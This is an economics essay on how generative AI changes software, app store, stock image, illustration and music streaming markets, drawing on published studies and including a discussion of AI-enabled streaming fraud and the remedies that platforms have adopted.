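| Stage | Rise with autocomplete | Rise from interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

All three generations together raised commits by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The effect on releases was 29 percent for programmers who adopted Claude Code and close to zero for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent, although different kinds of programmers may have chosen each tool.

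Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human work. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how well one can replace the other. At zero, a stage needs them in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs two wheels for every frame and can't use extra wheels without more frames. At a very high value, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

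Suppose a stage receives A times as much from the stage before while the human work stays the same. Its output then grows by a factor of

*[wA^r + 1 − w]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s.*

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, and w is the percentage by which output rises when the stage receives 1 percent more from the previous stage. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are s = 0.25 and w = 0.75, which give r = −3.

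With autocomplete, lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28. Applying the formula to that increase, and then to each stage's result in turn, gives gains of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 percent for the five later stages, close to the measured gains. If code were unlimited, the formula would give 59 percent more files and only 9.5 percent more releases. Autocomplete had therefore already produced nearly all the gains possible from faster code-writing alone.

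An elasticity of 0.25 isn't a permanent limit on AI, however. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to a single tool, assumed it is the same at every stage, and call the result suggestive. Agents already do part of the later work, such as preparing commits and pull requests, and their gains at those stages were well above what the model predicts from extra code alone. Each stage that AI takes over leaves one fewer where work has to wait for a person.

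Established programmers released perhaps 30 percent more software, while the number of new apps in the App Store doubled. Most of the difference probably comes from people who weren't programmers before. The study counts releases only by people who had already released software, and it leaves out tools such as Replit and Lovable, which are mainly for beginners. TechSpot reports that people with little or no coding experience are driving the current surge, whereas professional developers drove the 2016 boom.

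### What flat use can mean

Demirer and colleagues tracked new products in four marketplaces up to May 2026 to see whether the extra software reached anyone. Monthly releases in the App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, they fell from over 120,000 in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, and have since recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no surge.

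For every marketplace except SourceForge, the economists also measured the total use of each month's new products in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play and in the Chrome store, and ratings in the App Store, which doesn't publish downloads. Total use in 2025 was about the same as in 2024 in the App Store and on Google Play, and it kept falling in the Chrome store. App Store releases rose about 30 percent in 2025, so the average new app there got about 23 percent fewer ratings.

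Total use of new apps would have risen if the additional ones had won users from established apps, but it didn't. The additional apps either took users from other new apps or, as seems more common, had hardly any users. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025.

An app that nobody opens takes no sales from anybody, so the waste is mainly its maker's time and the space it takes up in the store. About 280,000 more apps appeared in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, or 140,000 a quarter. As a rough estimate, if each took 20 hours to make and an hour is worth $15, the time spent on them was worth $42 million a quarter. People worldwide spend about $43.6 billion a quarter on apps, so even if every extra app were worthless, the wasted time would equal about 0.1 percent of spending. At 100 hours per app,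 it would be about 0.5 percent.

Users have limited time, so they could also benefit from new apps without using apps more. Someone who replaces a passable recipe app with a better one may spend the same time using it. Demirer and colleagues reject this explanation because apps that suited users better would attract at least a modest audience, and a growing share of new apps doesn't.

But the number of successful apps can rise even as the share that succeed falls. When the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rises from 79 to 86 percent, the share that reach ten falls from 21 to 14 percent. If releases double in the meantime, a third more apps reach ten ratings. In the Chrome store, the share of extensions that reached ten downloads fell from 82 to 69 percent, so a rise in releases of about a fifth was enough to increase the number that reached them. The same total use may therefore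 be spread over more apps, which could happen because people are finding apps that suit them better or because they are choosing at random among near-copies.

Some apps are worth making for a single user. Under a ten-rating threshold, a game like UnJumbl counts as a failure even if its maker plays it every day. Store data can't show how many of the extra apps are of this kind.

The third possibility is a lag, since a good app usually needs several rounds of changes after its first users complain, and Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data on apps from the agent era. E-books give some support for this, since few AI books were among the most-read titles of 2023 but many were by 2025. Apps may be slower to catch on than books, though, because a reader who finishes a novel needs another one, while a person with a decent habit tracker can keep it for years.

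Crowding could also be hiding good apps. In Ershov's study of Google Play, 1 percent more apps in a category meant 0.65 percent fewer downloads for each. The additional apps of 2025, about 140,000, were about 7 percent of the App Store's 2 million or so, so crowding of that strength would have reduced each app's use by about 4 percent, far less than 23 percent. Crowding could explain more if the new apps are concentrated in a few categories, or if it hurts new apps more than established ones. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that the added apps appealed to fewer people.

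By contrast, a writer at MacStories, which reviews apps for Apple devices, describes a "deluge" of pitches from developers since late 2025 but no meaningful fall in the proportion of good apps. The writer had expected a big change and concedes that the site may be partly insulated. Developers who pitch to a review site probably care more about their apps than those who upload something and move on. If so, both accounts can be right, and the stores may be gaining more good apps along with a much larger number of unused ones.

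The same article reports that experienced developers are updating their existing apps faster. These updates may be the most valuable thing AI has done for app users so far, but counts of new apps don't include them.

### When Europe lost half its new apps

Making apps became more expensive in May 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The law restricts how companies may collect and use personal data, from which many free apps had earned their income, and complying with it costs developers money. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google Play between 2016 and 2019 and found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the store and cut the number of new ones by half.

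The economists then estimated a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to make them. They calculated that, in the long run, the law reduces both consumer surplus and total app use by about a third. They didn't put a value on the privacy that users gained, so the estimate doesn't show whether the law was worthwhile overall. The loss is large because of the random long tail, since a law that halves the number of new apps also keeps out some that would have become popular.

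If the relationship held equally in reverse, doubling the number of new apps would raise total use by about half. Total use has not risen nearly that much. This may be partly because Janssen and colleagues calculated a long-run effect, while Demirer and colleagues observed three months.

The two changes also affected different makers. The apps that Europe lost would have come from people willing to spend the time and money an app took in 2018, which suggests they expected a fair number of users. AI brings in people who found an app worth making only once it took just a weekend and a subscription. Their apps can still be surprise successes, but each is less likely to be one. The value of an extra app therefore depends on how many apps already exist and on what kind of maker it comes from, so the loss from halving entry in 2018 is a poor guide to the gain from doubling it in 2026.

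### Software that never reaches a store

Many of the new programs are not for sale. Malo and colleagues examined whether organisations now build software that they would once have bought. A company that pays for a professional image editor may use it only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds, so it needs to reproduce only those functions. Building makes sense if the cost of writing, checking, hosting and repairing the tool, plus the expected cost of its failures, is less than the cost of subscribing to and running the bought product.

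Some organisations already use coding agents to make software they would otherwise have bought. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, carried out in May and June 2026, in which 32 percent said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its staff could make the equivalent with coding agents. In a separate survey of programmers, 18.6 percent of the 13,338 who build software for their own workplace said they were replacing paid products. Most of the 13,338 were writing small scripts or internal tools, which may do jobs that no product on the market did.

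Spending figures don't yet show a shift toward in-house software. Packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software that firms made in-house fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. But statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figures wouldn't change if a team built twice as much for the same pay.

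Open-source alternatives to commercial products are multiplying, too. For 12 well-known products, Malo and colleagues found 575 open-source projects that seem to do the same job, a third of them less than two years old. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, appeared after February 2025. The researchers found no new alternatives to QuillBot, which rephrases text, and an AI assistant can do some of that work without a separate app.

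Making something that resembles a commercial product is still much easier than making one people can rely on. In the autumn of 2026, the open-source Craft project produced 12 applications modelled on programs such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD in 12 days of public development. In its own plans, the project rates the typical application as 50 percent ready for real work.

A private tool avoids some of the waste of a crowded store because nobody else has to look past it, but it can still be wasteful. Suppose a team pays $1,200 a year for a screen recorder and could build and maintain its own for $900. The team would save $300 by building, but the vendor would lose $1,200 in revenue and save almost nothing in costs, so total welfare would fall by about $900. The copy is worth making overall only if the team values it at least $900 more than the original.

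The best outcome may be that the vendor lowers its price because the team could build the tool itself. If the price drops to $850, the team saves more than it would by building, and nobody spends $900 on a duplicate. Malo and colleagues expect this pressure on prices to come before vendors lose many customers. But vendors still have to recover the cost of creating their products, so if prices fell far enough, some useful software would never be made.

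## Do AI images drive out human artists, and do buyers lose by it?

AI could make saleable pictures before it could write readable novels or working apps, so its effect on human creators has had the most time to show up in pictures. The best evidence comes from stock-image sites, which license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists.

### A marketplace that let AI in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest of these sites. In December 2022 it announced that it would accept AI-generated images, except those of real brands, which it excluded for copyright reasons. Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords and compared ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with a control group of 395 brand keywords, such as "Starbucks". Anything else that affected the whole site should have affected both groups.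 The Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) summarises a later version of the study, which Goldberg presented in May 2026.

| Change per month in markets open to AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
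| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

In the 2025 version, images rose by about 119 percent and sales by about 48 percent. Its introduction gives these increases as 78 and 39 percent, but those figures are differences in logarithms. The estimates may differ so much between versions because a typical market sold only about five new images a month, and percentages are unstable when counts are that small. Every change is in the same direction in both versions.

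The 2026 figures imply that a market that had sold 100 new images a month went on to sell 182, of which 72 were human-made and 110 were AI images. Human-made images lost 28 sales, so about a quarter of the AI images' sales replaced sales of human-made images and the rest were new. This probably overstates the new sales. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, so they counted new images that sold at least once and would miss sales taken from the site's older stock of almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers also pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. A subscriber who hasn't used up the allowance can take another image at no extra cost, so an extra sale may be worth little to the buyer.

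Some human sellers may have dropped out of the count because they switched entirely to AI, since the site requires a label on any image made even partly with it. But few can have switched in the six months between the announcement and the start of the policy, when the number of people selling human-made images fell 16 percent and the number of sellers of any kind fell 14 percent. About three-quarters of the eventual fall in human sellers had happened by then, before many AI images were on sale. Many artists seem to have left because of what they expected, or in protest, rather than because they had already lost sales.

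In the 2026 figures, the number of human sellers fell to 71 percent of its earlier level, their uploads to 85 percent, and their sales to 72 percent. On average, each remaining seller had to upload about a fifth more images to make about the same number of sales. The weaker artists seem to have been the ones who left, which should have raised average sales per seller. Since that average barely changed, the typical artist who stayed probably sold less than before.

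### What the buyers got

Goldberg and Lam estimated quality by training a program on images from before the change to predict from a picture's content whether it would sell. By this measure, new images improved by 10 percent overall and human-made ones by 2 percent in the 2026 version. But the program gives high scores to pictures that resemble past successes, so it can score the hundredth glossy office scene as high as the first.

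The evidence on variety is weaker. The 2025 version reported that variety rose 28 to 35 percent, though its main estimate implies a rise of only about 6 percent. According to the 2026 summary, AI images are concentrated in a narrow range of content, which may limit their value to buyers, and human artists have moved into niches.

Goldberg and Lam's model allows for a much worse outcome, in which AI images are cheap enough to flood the market and poor enough that buyers stop searching and sales fall. That didn't happen here, since sales rose, but the chance that any one image sold did fall. For human-made images, it dropped by nearly 6 percentage points from about 24 percent in the 2025 version.

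The site's rules probably did much to keep the large influx of images useful. Reviewers check every submission by hand and reject near-copies. Buyers can filter out AI images, and sellers who hide their use of AI lose their accounts. All images cost the same, so AI sellers couldn't undercut human ones, but buyers also didn't get lower prices from cheaper production. Results could be very different on a site without these rules.

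The data also end in early 2024. By May 2025, Adobe Stock (formerly Fotolia) held about 313 million AI images and 342 million others, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). The AI images had accumulated in three years, compared with about 20 years for the others.

### Illustrators lose their audience

Pixiv is a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, where viewers look at illustrations for free and some artists turn their followers into paying subscribers. In October 2022, Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style. The next month, AI made about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics, because the generator couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) therefore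 uses comic artists as the control group for illustrators.

Over the next six months, illustrators who had been on the site before the launch uploaded 10.1 percent fewer pictures than expected from the comparison with comic artists. The fall was 14.3 percent for those who mostly posted links to places where they sold their work, and about 15 percent for the most prolific 1 percent. The least prolific half uploaded about 7 percent more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches. Earlier studies of prominent artists found declines of 21 to 38 percent, so their reactions are a poor guide to the average artist's.

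Fewer than 0.5 percent of these illustrators posted mostly AI images after the launch, and newcomers made about 90 percent of the AI pictures. A newcomer using AI uploaded 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like, fell by 28 to 32 percent per human-made illustration, much more than uploads did. If viewers had a fixed number of bookmarks and treated all new pictures alike, human artists would have lost 22 percent of their bookmarks with an AI share of 22 percent. The measured loss is larger, which suggests that AI pictures drew most of their attention away from human-made ones. Some viewers may also have moved to comics, which would exaggerate the measured loss.

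The pattern across subjects supports this. Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art based on franchises such as Pokémon, and AI users favoured some franchises over others. Kim and colleagues estimate that when the number of new AI pictures in a franchise equalled half its earlier monthly total, human pictures there received about 45 percent fewer bookmarks than in a franchise without AI, and artists uploaded about 7 percent fewer pictures. The drop in uploads is only marginally significant. The illustrators facing the most AI pictures also began drawing from more franchises and avoiding tags, such as hair colours, that were common on AI pictures.

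Viewers may have lost little by the change. AI illustrations averaged 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, compared with 75 for human ones, so viewers liked them almost as much. But six months is a short time, and Kim and colleagues couldn't see what artists earned. Comic artists' protection may also have been temporary, since newer image generators keep characters much more consistent.

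### Why photographers left and authors didn't

Established e-book authors have not released fewer books since AI arrived, and total releases of books with no detected AI text have held roughly steady. Photographers have responded differently, probably in large part because they lost more sales. AI books reduced sales of human-written books by about 5 percent in 2025, while AI images reduced sales of human-made images by about 28 percent. Readers often follow a particular author, but a buyer who needs a picture of a tennis ball seldom cares who took it. AI books also had few readers until 2025, so authors may respond later than photographers did.

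Photographers may also have to travel, hire models and get permissions for each shoot, so a modest fall in sales can make the next shoot not worth doing. Goldberg and Lam found some sign that such obstacles also protect artists. Anyone selling a picture of a person needs that person's written permission, which is hard to get for an invented face that resembles somebody. In markets for pictures of people, 20 percent of human sellers left, compared with 24 percent elsewhere, although the number of new images rose faster.

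### When crowd-out is a loss

*Crowd-out*, a fall in human-made output caused by AI-made competitors, can benefit society. If an AI image serves a buyer as well as a photograph would, nobody needs to pay for the trip to take the photograph. Other sellers gain the income the photographer loses.

Suppose a photographer spends $200 on a shoot and sells 250 licences for the pictures. The site in Goldberg and Lam's study pays artists about $1 per licence on its plan of ten images for $30 a month, so the photographer earns $250. If AI images take 28 percent of the sales, earnings fall to $180, which doesn't cover the shoot, so the photographer gives it up. The 180 buyers who would still have chosen the photographs use AI images instead. Society gains if each of them loses less than $1.11 of value, because their total loss is then less than the $200 saved on the shoot. If each loses more, society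 is worse off.

The photographer can't prevent that loss, even if buyers would pay an extra $2 for a real photograph, because the site sets one price. Crowd-out is more likely to be wasteful where prices are fixed. No study has measured how much the remaining buyers of human-made pictures would lose if those pictures disappeared.

Buyers of some products don't seem to value human involvement for its own sake. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, paid people to design small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, and had an AI system design others with no human input. Buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. They were also willing to pay less for games by 180 people with creative jobs than for the AI's, and being told whether a person or the AI had designed a game made no detectable difference. But buyers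 played each game for only about a minute, and people may care more about who made a painting or a song.

Makers can lose pride and enjoyment that buyers' payments don't measure. About 81 percent of the designers were at least moderately proud of their game, and nearly half said they loved designing it. On average they would have paid 41 cents to do the task rather than skip it, although that figure includes the payment they expected for the game. People who enjoy drawing can keep doing it unpaid, but those who need the income may have to spend those hours on other work.

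Buyers could also lose if artists who adopt AI make worse pictures. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, which showed that AI reduces the reward for further effort, can be misleading here. Its illustrators used AI as a tool and didn't face AI competitors. They all drew one picture without AI, and the main group of 168 drew another with access to it. Those who used AI reached a score of 53 out of 100 within 15 minutes, compared with an hour without it. With access to AI, 77 percent spent less time on their picture.

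The experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't show that AI lowered the quality of illustrators' work. They emphasise that 36 percent of the illustrators made a worse picture with AI than without it, but if AI had no effect on quality, about half would have scored lower on their second picture by chance. The other 64 percent improved, and average quality rose slightly, though that rise could be due to chance.

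It does suggest that skill became less valuable. Without AI, artists who drew a better first picture also tended to draw a better second one, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation was only 0.13 among those who used AI for the second picture. Buyers may be just as well served, but skilled illustrators have less of an advantage.

### Fewer originals to learn from

AI systems learned to make pictures by training on human ones. Goldberg and Lam cite an estimate that the company Midjourney trained its generator on over 100 million images without their owners' consent. If AI drives out the people who make originals, future systems will have fewer new ones to learn from. An original's value to future users of AI is an externality because the artist can't charge them for it, much as radio stations can't charge listeners. People might therefore make too few originals even if today's buyers lose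 nothing.

In 2020 Unsplash, a free photography site, released 25,000 images for training commercial AI systems. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes how Christian Peukert, Alexander Staub and colleagues compared the photographers in this dataset with others on the site. Those in the dataset later uploaded about 40 percent fewer new images and were more likely to leave. The researchers estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4 percent and raised repetition by 2.5 percent.

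These photographers withheld work from a site that had given their photos to AI developers, rather than being driven out by cheaper competitors. They were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash's paid service, which bars AI training, so payment and control over their work might bring many of them back. They may have kept taking the pictures they withheld, but they didn't post them on Instagram instead, since their activity there didn't change.

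Crowd-out also slows the growth of the stock of human-made pictures, though it doesn't shrink it. Suppose people add 5 percent a year to the pictures available for training. If they make 15 percent fewer new pictures, as in Goldberg and Lam's 2026 version, growth falls to 4.25 percent and the stock doubles in about 17 years instead of 14. The loss is more serious for new subjects, such as next year's streets and clothes, because only someone with a camera can record them. Artists who move into niches that AI covers badly may be supplying the most useful training examples.

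The theoretical paper *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* models people who contribute to a shared resource because they care about its quality. In the model, when AI trained on their work can supply similar contributions, people have more reason to make ones that take more effort, and overall quality rises. This may describe volunteers well, but a photographer who lives on licence fees loses income when buyers choose AI images instead.

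## What happens when sellers are paid from a shared pool?

A photographer who sells licences loses income when buyers pick other pictures, but a musician on a streaming service can lose income even when listeners play their songs as often as before. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for unlimited listening. The service keeps part of the money and puts the rest in a pool, which it usually divides among artists by their share of all plays. This is called *pro-rata* payment.

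### A million dollars and a hundred million plays

Suppose the pool holds $1,000,000 a month and subscribers play tracks 100 million times, so each play earns one cent. Someone uploads a batch of AI-made tracks, and subscribers play them a million times instead of other songs. The uploader receives $10,000, which is almost pure business stealing because all of it would otherwise have gone to other artists.

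The other artists lose almost as much if subscribers play the new tracks on top of their usual listening. There are then 101 million plays, each worth 0.99 cents, and the uploader receives $9,901. All of that comes out of the other artists' payments, even though their songs are played as often as before.

The pool grows only if more people subscribe. If a subscription costs $10 a month and $7 of that goes into the pool, the new tracks cover their own royalties once they attract about 1,430 subscribers or keep that many from leaving. A batch of background music much like what the service already has probably won't do that.

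Listeners may still enjoy the new tracks, and the money that other artists lose goes to the uploader rather than being wasted. But the uploader can profitably spend up to $10,000 making tracks that listeners like no better than the old ones. The people who wrote the town guides were in the same position, because they too competed for a fixed sum. Kindle Unlimited also pays authors from a shared pool, and AI books seemed to lag behind human-written ones by less there than elsewhere.

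Under a flat fee, a song that someone loves earns the same per stream as one that plays while they sleep. The band Vulfpeck increased its royalties by releasing an album of silent tracks and asking fans to stream it overnight (Yu, 2026, *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*).

### Plays without listeners

Vulfpeck's plays came from real fans, but an uploader can also open accounts and have software play the tracks, so the music doesn't have to please anyone. In the example, about 143,000 subscribers each play 700 tracks a month. A bot, or automated account, costs its owner the same $10 as any other account and earns that back by playing 1,000 tracks, which takes less than two hours a day at three minutes a track. If the service overlooks accounts that play up to 2,100 tracks a month, three times the average, each bot can earn $21 a month.

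Each fake play lowers the value of every play, so fraud becomes less profitable as bots multiply. Yu proves that this limits the number of fake plays, and offers the result as a defence of pro-rata payment. But by Yu's formula, if a great many uploaders cheat, bots in the example stay profitable until there are about 175,000 of them, which is more than the number of real subscribers. A play is then worth less than half a cent, and real artists share $476,000 instead of $1,000,000.

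The fraudsters only break even at that point, so the missing $524,000 has gone to the service, which keeps $3 of every bot's subscription. A service that let this happen would soon lose its artists' trust, but in the short run it has less to gain from catching bots than the artists do.

Yu also finds that artists with few genuine plays are the ones who cheat, because fake plays reduce the value of an artist's own real ones. Someone who uploads thousands of AI tracks under invented names has no real plays to protect. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) proves that detecting suspicious activity under pro-rata payment is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

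Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a scheme of this kind from 2017 to 2024. He used hundreds of thousands of AI songs and had bots play them billions of times, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026) reports that he had up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, and WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that they generated 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023. If 10,000 accounts produced those plays, each played about 270 tracks a day. If Smith had 200,000 songs online, each got only about 400 plays that month, few enough to look like a minor artist's audience. He probably needed so many songs to keep the plays per song this low, and AI let him produce them cheaply.

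Smith pleaded guilty, and on October 6, 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. It was the first criminal case of AI-assisted streaming fraud in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted about four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026), which also reports that Smith lied when services questioned his plays and that he agreed to return the $8 million he had made. Danish authorities had already prosecuted a streaming fraudster, and a higher court increased the sentence on appeal.

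Smith's scheme took $8 million from artists in total, but his lawyers were roughly right in arguing that it hardly affected any single artist. Spotify alone paid out $10 billion for music in 2024, according to its *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception*, while Smith took a little over $1 million a year from several services. A musician who earned $10,000 a year from streaming would have lost about a dollar a year, and hardly anyone would investigate a loss that small.

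### Half the uploads and little of the listening

The best figures on AI music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run its own AI detector since January 2025. The table combines Deezer's announcements with earlier figures from We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

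| Date | Fully AI-made tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| June 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

AI uploads have grown ninefold while other uploads have hardly changed, so there is no sign yet that musicians are releasing less. Deezer's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), still puts AI uploads at nearly 90,000 a day. It also gives a total of more than 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026. That is about 10 million more than the daily figures imply, perhaps because Deezer also found AI tracks among its older music.

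AI tracks get 1 to 3 percent of plays on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent of plays across the whole catalogue, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If the 85 percent still holds, non-fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays.

Deezer's 85 percent figure doesn't establish its conclusion that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. The figure is a share of plays, and fraudsters generate plays in bulk. A million songs by hobbyists with three plays each would barely affect it. Most fraud doesn't depend on AI music either. If AI tracks had 1 to 3 percent of plays in 2025 too, they accounted for between a tenth and a third of the fraudulent plays, and the rest went to tracks that Deezer didn't classify as fully AI-made. Deezer also sells its detector to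 other companies, so it gains if they worry about AI fraud.

Deezer keeps AI music out of its recommendations and playlists, so the low listening figures don't show that people dislike it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 percent of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a large collection isn't much listening, but the 57 percent figure suggests that AI music would get more plays on Deezer if the service recommended it.

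### What the services have changed

In late 2023, Spotify announced that a track would earn royalties only if it had at least 1,000 plays in the past year. It also began charging for fraudulent plays and changed how it pays for recordings of noise. One stated aim was to "drive more money to more popular artists", as quoted in *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025).

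The minimum costs small human artists some income. At a cent a play, a musician with 30 songs that each get 900 plays a year loses $270. Someone who uploads 100,000 tracks that get ten plays each loses far more, their entire $10,000. Actual rates are usually well below a cent, so the real losses are probably smaller. The minimum hardly affects a musician who hopes for a hit, since a hit would easily pass it.

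The minimum may do little against bots. At 400 plays a month, each of Smith's songs would have passed 1,000 plays within three months. Yu shows that a low minimum changes nothing, because cheaters already exceed it. A slightly higher one can lead them to buy more fake plays to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off. This result is theoretical and assumes that the service's ability to detect fraud stays the same. In practice, a minimum forces fraudsters to concentrate their plays on fewer tracks, which should make the fraud easier to catch.

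Spotify has also built a spam filter that targets mass uploads, duplicates with altered details and tracks just over 30 seconds long, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. Short tracks attract spammers because a 31-second track earns as much per play as a long one. An hour of 31-second tracks brings in 116 royalties, compared with 20 for an hour of three-minute songs.

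McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, reports that Spotify took more than 50 million AI slop and spam tracks out of its recommendations in a year and deleted more than 75 million spam tracks. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, points out that the 50 million may still be on the service. Spotify had already given the 75 million figure when it announced the filter in 2025, so it isn't clear how many tracks it has deleted since. It still pays for tracks made with AI if they aren't spam, according to Tubefilter (2026). These figures don't include how many plays the tracks had, so we can't tell from them how much money the removals saved for other artists.

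Deezer goes further and excludes fraudulent plays from royalties. If those plays make up 8 percent of the total, they would otherwise take $80,000 of the $1,000,000 in the example. In July 2026 Deezer said it would also delete AI tracks that people had used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. It says AI tracks get a small share of listening because it excludes them from recommendations. That is plausible, but there is no comparison group to show what the share would have been otherwise. The exclusion hasn't discouraged uploads. Makers can send the same track to many services at once, so one service's rules have little effect on whether a track is worth making.

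The detector's mistakes can harm human artists. Deezer says it wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. With about 90,000 human-made uploads a day, that is at most nine wrong flags a day, or roughly 3,300 a year. The artists affected may lose recommendations, which unknown musicians need more than famous ones.

### Paying by each subscriber's listening

Another reform, *user-centric* payment, would replace the single pool by dividing each subscriber's $7 among the artists that subscriber plays. A bot would then cost $10 and return at most $7, however many tracks it played. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this method also makes it unprofitable to pay real subscribers' fees in return for plays. Fraud using stolen accounts could still be profitable, because the fraudster wouldn't pay the $10.

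User-centric payment doesn't prevent dilution by tracks that people really play. If every subscriber in the example gives 1 percent of their plays to the AI-made batch, its uploader still gets $10,000. The payment method matters more for background music. A subscriber who plays 7,000 tracks a month directs $70 to artists under pro-rata payment, but only the $7 they add to the pool under user-centric payment.

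*Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) finds strong arguments for the user-centric method, but it also describes research showing that artists with heavy listeners earn more under pro-rata payment. The effect of user-centric payment on small human artists would therefore depend on how much their fans listen. A folk singer whose fans listen for an hour a week would probably gain, while an equally obscure maker of study music, whose fans listen for much longer, would probably lose.

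User-centric payment also makes plays very unequal in value. A play earns 70 cents if the listener plays ten tracks a month, but a tenth of a cent if the listener plays 7,000. Ghosh and colleagues propose a variant that is equally resistant to fraud and pays more fairly per play. A service could also combine user-centric and pro rata payment. By Yu's formula, if bots can play 2,100 tracks a month without detection, the service in the example could pay out at most 21 percent of the money pro rata without making fraud profitable.

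### What an unheard track costs

A track that nobody hears takes up almost no attention, but the service still has to store and check it. If each track takes up 30 megabytes, 90,000 a day add up to roughly a million gigabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year's uploads costs about $20,000 a month, or several times that with backup copies. This is a small sum for an international service, but Deezer announced in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) that it no longer stores high-resolution versions of AI tracks. Checking is probably also cheap per track, because software does most of it.

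Royalties for genuine listening are modest too. If AI tracks get 0.15 to 0.45 percent of plays from real people, they take $1,500 to $4,500 of every $1,000,000 in the pool, and that money is a transfer. Fraud costs more. Ghosh and colleagues cite an estimate of $300 million a year for the industry, about 1 percent of streaming revenue in 2023. Much of that is also a transfer, including the subscriptions that fraudsters buy for their bots. The waste is the computers, fake identities and working hours that fraudsters use to produce plays nobody hears, and what the services spend to catch them.

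## What does it cost when buyers cannot tell good from bad?

A *trust cost* is what buyers, honest sellers and platforms lose or spend because nobody can see a product's quality or origin before purchase. A streaming subscriber who dislikes a track can skip it at no extra cost, but a reader who buys a $27 biography pays before finding out whether its facts are true. Someone who follows a faulty diet plan may never learn that it was faulty.

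### Paying for the average product

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a market can be destroyed when buyers cannot see the quality of what they are buying. His paper, "The Market for 'Lemons'", takes its title from American slang for a car that turns out to be defective after someone has bought it.

Suppose a good product is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 6 to supply, while a bad one is worth nothing and costs almost nothing. For an e-book, the 6 is the cost of writing divided by the number of copies the author expects to sell. Buyers who can't tell the products apart will pay what the average one is worth, which is 10q if q is the share of good ones. Sellers of good products need at least 6, so they leave once q falls below 0.6.

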